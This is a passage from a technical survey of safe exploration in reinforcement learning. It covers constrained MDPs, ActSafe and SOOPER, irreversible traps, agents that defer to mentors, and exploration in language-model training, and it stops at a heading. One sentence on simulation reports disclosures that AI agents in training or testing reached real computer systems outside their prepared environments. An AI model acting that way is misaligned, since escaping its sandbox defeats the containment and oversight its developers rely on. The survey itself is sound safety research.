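One common way to solve a CMDP is to multiply harm by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The weight rises while the policy's harm is over the allowed limit and falls otherwise. If the agent measures harm in the real environment, it can find the right weight only by exceeding the limit.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) moves much of this trial and error into a learned world model. Its algorithm, LAMBDA, simulates a policy in several models drawn from an approximate posterior. It takes the highest predicted return as its estimate of reward and the highest predicted cost as its estimate of harm. The paper tests LAMBDA on six Safety-Gym tasks, in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding obstacles. A policy counted as safe if its average cost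 was at most 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a safe policy could still have some collisions.

After training, LAMBDA was the only agent tested that met the budget on all six tasks, though it never learned to push the box to its goal. It trained for one or two million steps, compared with 10 to 100 million for the model-free baselines, but its average cost during training was similar to theirs. Satisfying the constraint throughout learning remained an open problem.

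Safe exploration requires the stricter condition that J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n, including the first, where π_n is the policy the agent runs in episode n. An agent with no prior information about its environment cannot guarantee this, because any policy it tries first might be harmful. All the methods below therefore start with at least one policy that is already safe.

### How a safe set grows

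Suppose a warehouse robot can drive at any constant speed, the cost budget is 1, and a speed of 1 metre per second is known to be safe. The designer also knows that the expected cost changes by at most 1 for each extra metre per second. Runs at 1 metre per second show that the expected cost at that speed is at most 0.5. The expected cost at 1.5 metres per second is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the robot may try any speed up to 1.5. If runs at 1.5 then show an expected cost of at most 0.7, the limit rises to 1.8.

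The agent has to collect data near the edge of the safe set, since more runs at 0.5 metres per second would not expand that set. If speeds from 2 to 3 metres per second are dangerous but higher speeds are safe, the agent never reaches the higher ones because it cannot skip the dangerous range.

Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced this method in 2015 with SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a few parameters without trying an unsafe setting. In 2016, Matteo Turchetta and colleagues extended it to tasks with finitely many states in SafeMDP. SafeMDP uses similarities between states to predict which untried ones are safe, and it requires a safe way back from each new state. According to As and colleagues, methods of this kind have worked well on real systems with little data, but they are hard to use for policies with more than a few parameters.

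Optimism about reward is not enough to expand the safe set. Suppose a delivery robot has two policies in its safe set, a long route with a reward of 5 and a slow drive to the foot of a ramp with a reward of 1. A shortcut over the ramp would have a reward of 10, but the robot doesn't know how well its wheels grip there, so the shortcut's worst-case cost is over the budget. The robot could learn about the grip from the slow drive. But an optimistic agent takes the long route every time, because the slow drive cannot earn more than 1 and the shortcut is not allowed. It never learns about the grip, so the shortcut's worst-case cost never falls. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason. The agent needs a reason to choose a safe policy that has a low reward but could make a better policy admissible.

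### ActSafe: expand first, then exploit

ActSafe applies this idea to a learned model of the environment. It keeps a set of plausible models and computes each policy's worst-case cost, P_n(π), which is the highest expected cost under any of them. If a policy π′ is already in the safe set, ActSafe admits a new policy π when

P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D(π, π′) limits how much the two policies' costs can differ. D depends on how far their actions differ and on known limits to how sharply costs and next states can change. If the true environment is among the plausible models, π′ costs at most P_n(π′), so π costs at most d.

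ActSafe learns in two stages, expansion and exploitation. During expansion, it ignores the task's reward and rewards the agent for epistemic uncertainty. Among the safe policies, it runs the one that would encounter the most uncertainty, judged by the plausible model in which that uncertainty is highest. The new data shrink the set of plausible models, which lowers worst-case costs, so more policies qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to exploitation and looks for the safe policy with the highest task reward.

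The proof assumes that the dynamics and costs have known smoothness limits, that the noise is normally distributed, that the agent starts with a safe policy, and that its model is strictly calibrated, meaning that the error bounds hold everywhere and at all times. Under these assumptions, As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs stays within the budget. After enough episodes, its final policy is also within ε of the best one that the safe set can reach in a chosen number of expansions. A better safe policy may exist beyond a gap that these expansions cannot cross.

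D is so conservative that the exact rule has little practical use. With episodes of 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and next states that change no faster than the actions, two policies whose actions differ by 0.001 have a D of at least 100, the highest cost an episode can have. The practical version therefore drops D and allows any policy whose worst-case cost under the current model set is at most d.

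As and colleagues describe this second set as a subset of the first, but that doesn't follow from the definitions, because the new rule can admit a policy unlike any earlier one. The safety argument still holds if the true environment is in the current model set, since a policy's true cost is then at most its worst-case cost.

### Tests of ActSafe

The experiments closest to the theory used Gaussian processes to model a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart. The pendulum task had a cost budget of zero, and ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version of ActSafe that planned with the average model exceeded the budget, as did OPAX, an exploration method without constraints, but both ended with a higher reward than ActSafe.

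For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of latent world models and a policy with 750,000 parameters. On Safety-Gym, it exceeded the budget far less than LAMBDA, which is based on the Dreamer world model, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is model-free. LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than ActSafe.

The expansion stage made a large difference on versions of the tasks that rewarded the robot only near the goal. ActSafe broke the constraint once and clearly outperformed an agent that pursued only the task's reward.

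ActSafe's safety also depended on how it searched for a policy. It uses a log barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as a policy's predicted cost approaches the budget. When As and colleagues replaced this with LAMBDA's method, which adjusts the weight on cost during training, the agent sometimes exceeded the budget during learning, even though its cost estimates were still pessimistic.

### SOOPER: a fallback policy that takes over in time

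During ActSafe's expansion stage, the agent may perform the task arbitrarily badly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that doesn't need a separate expansion stage. SOOPER does need a cautious fallback policy, trained in a simulator or from recorded data, that meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

In each episode, the agent runs a new and more ambitious policy for as long as the fallback could still finish the episode within the budget. Before carrying out an action a in state s at step t, it checks whether

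cost so far + γᵗ × Q_c(s, a) < d.

Q_c(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and then following the fallback policy. If the inequality holds, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts. Because Q_c includes the cost of the proposed action, any switch to the fallback policy happens before the agent takes that action.

Finding the worst case over all plausible models is intractable. SOOPER instead simulates the fallback in the average model and adds λσ(s, a) to the cost of every step, where σ is the epistemic uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues prove that the resulting cost estimate is at least as high as the true worst case if λ is large enough. MOPO subtracts the same kind of penalty from the reward.

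For example, suppose a small race car has a budget of 10, λ is 10, and discounting is negligible. The table shows three checks.

| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted cost of the action and the fallback | λ × total uncertainty | Sum | Policy that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On open track | 4 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 9 | New |
| Next to an obstacle | 4.5 | 2.5 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 11 | Fallback |
| Same place, after more episodes | 4.5 | 2.5 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 8 | New |

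The predicted harm next to the obstacle is the same in both episodes. The car is allowed to continue in the second only because the prediction is less uncertain. The set of safe policies therefore grows without the agent having to list them.

The agent trains the new policy in its world model, where dangerous mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends wherever the fallback would take over in reality, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. If that estimate is 3, the agent learns to avoid the handover when it can find a permitted route worth more than 3. This turns the constrained task into an ordinary one that standard reinforcement learning can solve.

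SOOPER also adds a bonus proportional to σ to every simulated reward. σ therefore attracts the new policy to uncertain states and also makes the fallback take over earlier there. With this bonus, the agent explores and expands the safe set while learning the task.

Under assumptions similar to ActSafe's, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy has an expected discounted cost within the budget. They also bound the regret over N episodes by a multiple of Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics from about N log N steps. The bound on regret per episode shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7). This condition holds for very smooth dynamics but can fail for rougher ones.

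### Tests of SOOPER

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in simulators with the wrong physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then continued learning in the correct simulation. They used five tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. The baselines were SAILR, an earlier method that also hands over to a backup policy, and two standard CMDP methods that do not guarantee safety during learning. All three started from the same fallback policies.

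SOOPER met the budget throughout training on all five tasks, and on each it did at least as well as any other method that met the budget. It also remained safe when it learned from camera images, when its fallback came from two million recorded steps, and when random disturbances of up to a quarter of the largest possible action violated the proof's assumption about noise. The main comparisons did not include ActSafe, so they don't test whether learning in one stage loses less reward than learning in two.

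Further tests removed parts of the method. When simulated episodes no longer ended at the handover, the agent kept incurring high safety costs on two tasks, because nothing in training discouraged it from relying on the fallback. In another test, with a goal half the usual size, agents that learned a policy from scratch failed within 200 episodes. An agent that started from the trained policy but whose fallback could only brake learned more slowly than SOOPER. A fallback that can do part of the task therefore speeds up learning as well as limiting harm.

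The hardware test used a radio-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing a new action 60 times a second. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a light touch had a lower cost than a crash. With a fallback policy from a simulator, the car learned on the real track to earn about twice the fallback's reward, and its average cost stayed within the budget after every round of training. Wendl and colleagues repeated the trial five times, and they got a similar result with a fallback trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. This is stronger evidence than simulation alone, but it comes from one car on one small course.

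### What safety costs in samples

DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration) shows most clearly what an agent gives up for safety. It handles tasks small enough for a table of counts. The confidence intervals are computed from these counts, so their calibration needs no further assumption. The agent starts with a safe policy whose expected cost, d_b, is known and below the budget d.

DOPE adds a margin for uncertainty to every estimated cost. This alone would discourage the agent from trying anything new, so DOPE is optimistic in two ways. It adds a reward bonus at least H/(d − d_b) times as large as the cost margin, where H is the length of an episode, and it plans with the most favourable plausible transition probabilities. With high probability, every policy it runs is within the budget, and its regret over K episodes grows as

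|S|H³√(|A|K) / (d − d_b),

ignoring constants and logarithms. That is H/(d − d_b) times the bound for OptCMDP, an optimistic method that may exceed the budget while it learns.

Before any of this starts, the agent has to repeat its safe policy for about

|S|²|A|H⁴ / (d − d_b)²

episodes. Until then, the margins may be so wide that even the safe policy appears to exceed the budget. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a budget of 5, a safe policy with a cost of 4 requires about two million such episodes. If its cost is only 1, about 125,000 are enough. The unused part of the budget is what leaves room for exploration, and a starting policy that used all of it would leave none.

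Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a loop of three states and on a video-streaming task that limited the use of a fast connection, and it stayed within the limit in both. OptCMDP learned fastest on the streaming task but exceeded the limit substantially. OptPess-LP, an earlier safe method that used only the reward bonus, stayed within the limit but followed its starting policy for so long that it was still losing reward at a nearly constant rate when the test ended.

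The guarantee for ActSafe is even less useful for estimating training time. The number of episodes it requires grows at least in proportion to T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps per episode. Doubling T therefore multiplies the requirement by at least 64, and at T = 100, T⁶ alone is 10¹².

In practice, a safety constraint can slow exploration only slightly, or even speed it up. On a cart-pole task, ActSafe had explored enough after one million steps, while the unconstrained OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, the constraint kept ActSafe in a smaller region, which happened to contain the reward.

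### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The guarantees for ActSafe and SOOPER hold only if the true environment is among the plausible models. Suppose the race car's model has half the uncertainty it should have next to the obstacle. The sum in the table's second row is then 4.5 + 2.5 + 2 = 9 instead of 11, and the new policy keeps driving. If the obstacle is as dangerous as the wider margin allowed for, the expected cost exceeds the budget without warning.

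Underestimating uncertainty about a place also removes the bonus for exploring it. The agent then takes no extra care there and has no incentive to visit, so it may collect data there only if its planned route happens to pass through. In the exact version of ActSafe, the error can be permanent because the agent keeps only models that have been plausible after every episode so far. Once an overconfident estimate has excluded the true environment, later data cannot restore it. The practical version can recover because it considers only which models are plausible now.

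Overestimating uncertainty can stop learning, as with the robot at the loading dock. If doubling the margins puts every new action over the budget, the fallback controls the whole episode. Data from the fallback's route can eventually narrow the margins, unless the estimate stays too high no matter how much data the agent has.

The versions with neural networks depart from the proofs in several ways.

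| Requirement of the proof | ActSafe with images | SOOPER with neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Error bounds that hold for every state and action | Disagreement among latent world models | Disagreement among networks |
| A safe policy at the start | 200,000 initial steps during which harm carries no penalty | A policy from a simulator or recorded data |
| A penalty large enough to cover the worst case | λ tuned by the designer | λ varied as a setting |
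| The best policy for the stated objective | An approximate search | A fixed number of training updates |

In SOOPER, λ multiplies the uncertainty that is added to the cost of each step. The formula in the proof gives a λ of about 5,900 when γ = 0.99, the state has four components, costs are at most 1, the noise is 0.1 and the error bounds are two standard deviations wide. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 6 to the cost of every step, so the fallback would almost always be in control. A smaller λ lets the agent learn, but then the evidence that it is safe comes from experiments rather than the proof.

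ActSafe's initial period is also a large exception. It is 4% of training, but at 1,000 steps per episode that is 200 episodes without protection. The ActSafe paper calls this realistic if the agent can collect its first data under supervision. The paper also tests a replacement for this period, in which the agent explored a simulator for 300,000 steps and then moved to a version with different motors or floor friction. Without pessimism and the log barrier, the agent did not always stay within the budget after the move.

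Both of ActSafe's implementations may also underestimate lasting errors because, like PILCO, they draw a new prediction at each simulated step. With latent models, a penalty based on disagreement may miss the drift that Berger and colleagues found in Dreamer-style agents. SOOPER avoids this failure in most of its tests because its networks predict measured positions and speeds. However, its image-based version plans with codes from a pretrained encoder and could have the same problem.

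## Irreversible mistakes and asking for help

ActSafe and SOOPER limit the harm a robot may do in each episode, and the robot starts again after each one. But a helicopter that crashes on its first flight may never fly again. If a mistake is permanent, most of the guarantees in the earlier sections no longer apply.

### What a trap does to regret

A trap is a state that permanently lowers the reward an agent can earn. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example in which an agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing, while the other leads to a state where every later reward is 0. In a second environment the two actions are swapped, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

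The agent has to choose an action in the first round. If it picks the first action with probability q, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − q in one environment and q in the other. Over 1,000 rounds, its expected regret is at least about 500 in one of the environments, and this grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An exploration bonus doesn't help, because the agent can only tell the environments apart by taking an action that may trap it permanently.

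Regret guarantees usually assume either that every mistake is reversible or that the agent restarts, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. UCBVI assumes that the agent restarts after every episode. UCRL2's bound depends on the diameter, which is infinite if there is a state the agent cannot leave.

Some researchers instead measure regret in each episode from the agent's current state. By this measure, an agent that acts optimally inside a trap has no regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret in this sense across a broad enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

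### Keeping the way back open

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let an agent explore only where it can probably get back. A policy is δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random moment, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ, averaged over the agent's belief about the environment. For the helicopter, getting home means landing safely.

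The agent must use the same return policy in every environment it considers possible. Suppose the way out of a cave is on the left in one model and on the right in another, the two models are equally likely, and the wrong tunnel is a dead end. A way home exists in both models, but any return policy that commits to one tunnel works only half the time, so entering the cave is not 0.9-safe.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that takes less computation. They plan the return in the average model and subtract a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action does. For a move that either succeeds, with probability p, or leaves the agent where it is, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). This is zero if the result is certain and 0.5 if both results are equally likely. The test works with any exploration bonus.

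They simulated a rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. The table shows how much each explorer reduced the entropy of its height map in 15,000 steps, which is a measure of how much it learned.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
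|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater, so the rover learned more than twice as much under even the strictest constraint. An explorer that applied the 0.98 limit to the average model, without the penalty, did as badly as the unconstrained one. However, the algorithm replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as its new home. The 0.98 limit therefore applies only to each plan, and the risk over a whole journey may be much higher.

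Safe-set methods also require that the agent be able to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which introduced SafeMDP, claims guarantees similar to Moldovan and Abbeel's with less computation. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) call a state safe if the agent can confidently get from it to a known safe state. Their guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, but it requires deterministic transitions, an initial safe set, and known limits on how sharply outcomes change between similar states and actions.

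### Why a guarantee of optimality leads into traps

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study what happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent that is never restarted. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the gap between its policy's value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This is a weaker requirement than sublinear regret because past mistakes don't count.

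Suppose the agent often stands on a roof and, over its whole life, jumps off exactly five times. Another computable environment behaves like the real one until the sixth jump, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent observes the same things in both environments, so it never makes the sixth jump in either. It isn't asymptotically optimal in the second environment, because it is always one jump away from the maximum reward. To keep its guarantee of asymptotic optimality, the agent must jump infinitely often, and the same argument applies to anything else it repeatedly has the chance to do.

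If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 1,000 jumps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and this probability approaches zero as the jumps continue. By the theorem, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent no longer gets recurring opportunities to cause it with some minimum probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach its own destruction, because this would mean a great loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world.

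The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching the maximum, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the known agents with such guarantees, including one that uses Thompson sampling, try everything even without this assumption.

The breadth of the class of environments matters more. If the designers can rule out environments where jumping off a roof leads to paradise, the proof no longer shows that the agent must jump. Ruling them out requires knowledge that doesn't come from trial and error. Shrinking the class isn't enough, since Kosoy's example has only two environments.

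The theorem also does not cover Bayes-optimal agents, which may stop exploring, like the one that gave up on an untried arm after three failures. Stopping was a weakness in the bandit, but Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable where exploration can be fatal.

The theorem shows that eventual optimality in every computable environment is a bad goal for an agent that can be destroyed. It gives no bound on when the agent would be destroyed, so it doesn't predict that a particular robot will destroy itself within its working life.

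### What a question is worth

Suppose an untried action gives a reward of +10 with probability 0.99 and −2,000 with probability 0.01. Its expected value is 9.9 − 20 = −10.1, while refraining gives 0. An optimistic agent plans for the +10 and acts, whereas a pessimistic agent refrains, as does one that maximises expected value. If the agent can ask an expert who knows whether the action is safe, and asking reduces the reward by 1, it can ask first and act only if the action is safe. The expected value is then 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9.

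Asking can be worthwhile even if the expert makes mistakes. If the expert wrongly approves a fraction m of dangerous actions, asking is worth 8.9 − 20m, which is 6.9 at m = 0.1.

Asking is better than acting alone whenever the probability of disaster is above 1 in 2,000, because asking lowers the reward by 1 and a disaster lowers it by 2,000. The agent therefore needs to estimate that probability well. If it estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000 when the true risk is 1 in 100, it calculates a value of 9.8 for acting alone and doesn't ask.

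### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act for it. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. In a small grid with traps, Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps and earned more than its mentor, which avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee can still enter a trap while exploiting if its model generalises badly.

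In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the agent cautious when it exploits, too. The agent collects world models, starting with the most probable under its posterior, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among these models. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates the mentor's expected value under them. The mentor acts if this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

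This agent also matches or exceeds its mentor in the long run and defers with a probability that goes to zero. The main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened and that a program of limited complexity could detect. The agent never causes the event for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true environment. The proof reverses the paradise argument, using an environment that matches the real one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant c is that environment's prior probability divided by w. Until the event happens, the data fit both environments equally well, so if β is high enough, the agent keeps this one among its plausible models. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something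 else or defers. This holds even if the designers never thought of the event.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. With w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, β must be 0.9999999 to limit the risk to 1%. If the agent first watches the mentor until it assigns the true environment a probability of 0.5, β = 0.99995 is enough.

The larger drawback is computation. The agent must compute a posterior over a huge class of programs and find the plan with the best worst case among them, which Cohen and Hutter say is tractable only for very simple classes. The true environment and the mentor's policy must also be among those the agent considers. The theorem applies to welcome novelties as well as harmful ones. The first use of a life-saving treatment is as unprecedented as the first fatal overdose, so the mentor would have to go first in either case.

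The agent does more than imitate the mentor, though. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to pick the better action more than half the time.

### How few questions are enough

Kosoy gives bounds on the number of questions for a simpler setting, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action. The agent samples a hypothesis and follows the best policy for that hypothesis, as in posterior sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, the advisor acts and the agent watches. In the example with two swapped actions, one delegation is enough, because the advisor's choice shows which action is safe.

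For an effective horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the bound on regret grows as h^(3/4) and the bound on the number of delegations grows as h^(1/4). At 100 million steps, these factors are a million and 100. Both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses that factor is 1,000, so the regret bound is uninformative until h is about 10¹², even ignoring its other factors.

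Plaut and colleagues do without the list of hypotheses. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. It never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's choices. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

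They first prove that asking rarely isn't enough in general to avoid catastrophe. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other has at most a 0.00005 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent can't use what it learns in one section to choose an action in another. If it asks only a few hundred questions in a million rounds, it has to guess almost everywhere, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to a few in a million, even though a perfectly safe policy exists.

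The agent can learn if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent follows a standard learning rule and occasionally asks the mentor for help at random. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from any in which it saw the mentor take the proposed action. The agent uses this distance to estimate epistemic uncertainty, though Plaut and colleagues note that a detector of unfamiliar inputs could replace it.

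Both regret and the rate of asking go to zero as the number of rounds grows, but slowly if it takes many numbers to describe a situation. If it takes one number, the formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. If it takes ten, they give a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so the agent would still ask the mentor in most rounds.

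That paper left open whether similar guarantees are possible in MDPs with irreversible actions, where the agent also has to earn reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reports an algorithm with such guarantees. Its regret and number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even with infinitely many states and no resets.

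All of these results depend on the mentor. In most of them the mentor demonstrates an action, whereas the expert in the example above judges an action the agent proposes. Cohen and colleagues warn that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent attempted it. A mentor who is safe to copy may therefore be unreliable at judging an agent's proposals.

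### Simulation, demonstrations and oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, lists more practical approaches. One is to explore in simulation, where a crash does no real damage. A simulator can't reproduce everything, so the agent will probably still need some cautious exploration in the real world. Simulation also prevents real damage only if the agent can't act outside it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in training or under test had reached real computer systems outside the settings prepared for them.

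Demonstrations reduce the need to explore, because the agent starts from behaviour that has already worked. They provide less information about situations the demonstrator never entered, and an agent that goes beyond the demonstrated behaviour will end up in those situations.

Human oversight helps in those situations only if the agent asks in time. The agent may act too often or too fast for a person to check every action, so it has to judge which ones are risky enough to raise. Researchers have tried several triggers for asking, including a high predicted chance of a very low reward and a state unlike any the agent knows. Both fail if the agent is confidently wrong about a state that looks familiar.

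## Exploration in language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. Transitions are deterministic because each new token is added to the text. The reward usually comes only at the end, for instance when a program checks the final answer.

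With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁰³ possible texts of 20 tokens. An agent without pretraining would have to try them more or less one by one, as in the earlier task where only one sequence of choices earns a reward. A pretrained model starts out far more likely to produce a correct answer. If it gives each token of a correct 20-token answer a probability of 0.7, it will produce the whole answer with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250.

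A model that gives an answer probability p needs 1/p samples on average to produce it. If the probability is 1 in 1,250, the model needs 1,250 samples on average, and about 3,750 for a 95% chance of producing the answer at least once. If it is one in a billion, the model needs a billion samples on average. Exploration is therefore harder when the pretrained model gives less probability to good answers.

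### Coverage of the base model

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turned this idea into a theory. They measure feedback and computation separately. Feedback is the number of responses for which the learner obtains a reward, and computation is the number of responses it draws from a "sampling oracle", which returns one response to a prompt along with a list of d features describing it. The learner cannot list all possible responses, and it has features only for those it has drawn. It aims to maximize the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, the same kind of penalty that RLHF uses.

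Their coverage coefficient is

C = max over prompts x and responses y of π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

where π_ref is the base model and π\* is the best policy under the penalty. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the base model gives the good one a probability of 0.001. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. With β = 0.1, it gives the good response a probability of 0.96, so C is about 960. With β = 0.2, the penalty is stronger, the best policy raises the probability only to 0.13, and C is about 130. A small C means good coverage.

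A learner can succeed with little feedback even when coverage is poor. Online DPO, a standard method, samples responses from the current model and updates on their rewards, so in the worst case it needs about C rewards before it samples a good response by chance. XPO, a variant with an exploration bonus, needs only about d²/ε² rewards to get within ε of the best policy, regardless of C. But nobody knows how to compute its updates efficiently, even for simple models.

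Foster and colleagues proved that when coverage is poor, every algorithm in their framework needs a lot of computation. Their proof uses a problem in which one good response is hidden among many, and the learner has only three ways to find it. It can adjust the model's parameters and sample again, but the response stays rare until the parameters point in almost exactly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. It can draw about C samples from the base model. Or it can ask for the rewards of a fixed share of all possible responses.

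The theorem covers "linear softmax" policies, which are roughly language models with every layer frozen except the last. The proven minimum number of samples also cannot exceed the smaller of e^(β²d/2) and e^(1/(2β)). Ignoring constants, this limit is at most about 3,000 for any β when there are d = 4,096 features. The theorem shows that computation must depend on coverage, but it does not rule out a fast algorithm at realistic sizes.

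Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs little feedback and as little computation as the theorem allows, up to polynomial factors. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and measures how unfamiliar each pair's features are, using the same formula as the bonus in LSVI-UCB. It collects rewards only for pairs that are unfamiliar enough, which bounds the amount of feedback however many pairs it draws. It then fits a reward estimate and samples from the base model again, keeping responses with high estimated rewards more often. It does not use the estimate where it is still too uncertain. Each round adds new rewards, which improve the estimate.

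The guarantee is too loose for planning a training run. With 100 features, rewards up to 1, and β and ε both at 0.1, the formulas give about a million reward evaluations and 10¹⁴ × C samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The extra sampling also continues after training, since each answer from the finished policy takes about C samples from the base model. Foster and colleagues proved that linear softmax policies alone cannot replace this sampling. An algorithm that explores only with such policies, and returns one at the end, cannot both use little feedback and run in polynomial time, even when coverage is good.

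Exploring token by token can be much more efficient. In the 20-token example, C is at most 1,250 for the whole answer but at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, for each token. Under an extra assumption about the form of the best policy, the efficiency of one version of the algorithm depends on the per-token figure instead.

### Verifiable rewards and entropy collapse

Companies train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on a piece of code. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and normalizes each response's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then raises the probability of responses with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the others. If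 one response in a group of 16 is correct, its normalized reward is +3.9 and that of each other response is −0.26.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,250 appears in only 1.3% of groups. GRPO has no mechanism for seeking out such answers, so it relies on the model producing them by chance.

Training also tends to reduce the variety of what the model produces. The entropy of a model's next-token distribution measures how evenly it spreads its probability, and training normally lowers it as the model settles on good solutions. Entropy collapse is a sharp drop early in training, after which the model writes nearly the same solution every time. Like the bandit agent that never returns to arm B, the model no longer generates alternatives that could turn out to be better.

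Designers often try to prevent this by rewarding entropy, but the entropy of a model's outputs does not measure its epistemic uncertainty. A model that writes "0.5", "1/2" and "50%" equally often has an entropy of 1.58 bits over its answers, though all three are the same number and it has nothing to learn about which is right. An entropy bonus would push it to vary its notation further. A model that puts 99% of its probability on the wrong one of two answers has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, though it has a great deal to learn. The bonus would push this model away from its answer, but no harder than if that answer were correct.

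In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model is confidently wrong. They took correct and incorrect solutions to 20 mathematics problems, cut each one off just before a 32-token stretch of high or low entropy, and had the model finish it 64 times. When completing incorrect solutions, Qwen3-8B-Base reached a correct answer 3% of the time if the cut came before a low-entropy stretch and 16% if it came before a high-entropy one. When completing correct solutions, it reached a correct answer 63% of the time at low entropy and 42% at high entropy. Low entropy therefore indicates that the model will probably reach the same outcome again, whether or not it is right.

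Their training method uses this difference by strengthening uncertain choices more when the answer is correct and penalising confident choices more when it is wrong. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose to 20.2%, compared with 12.5% for GRPO. For a version of the model that had already learned to reason, the gain was much smaller, from 70.6% to 73.5%.

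### Does training find anything new?

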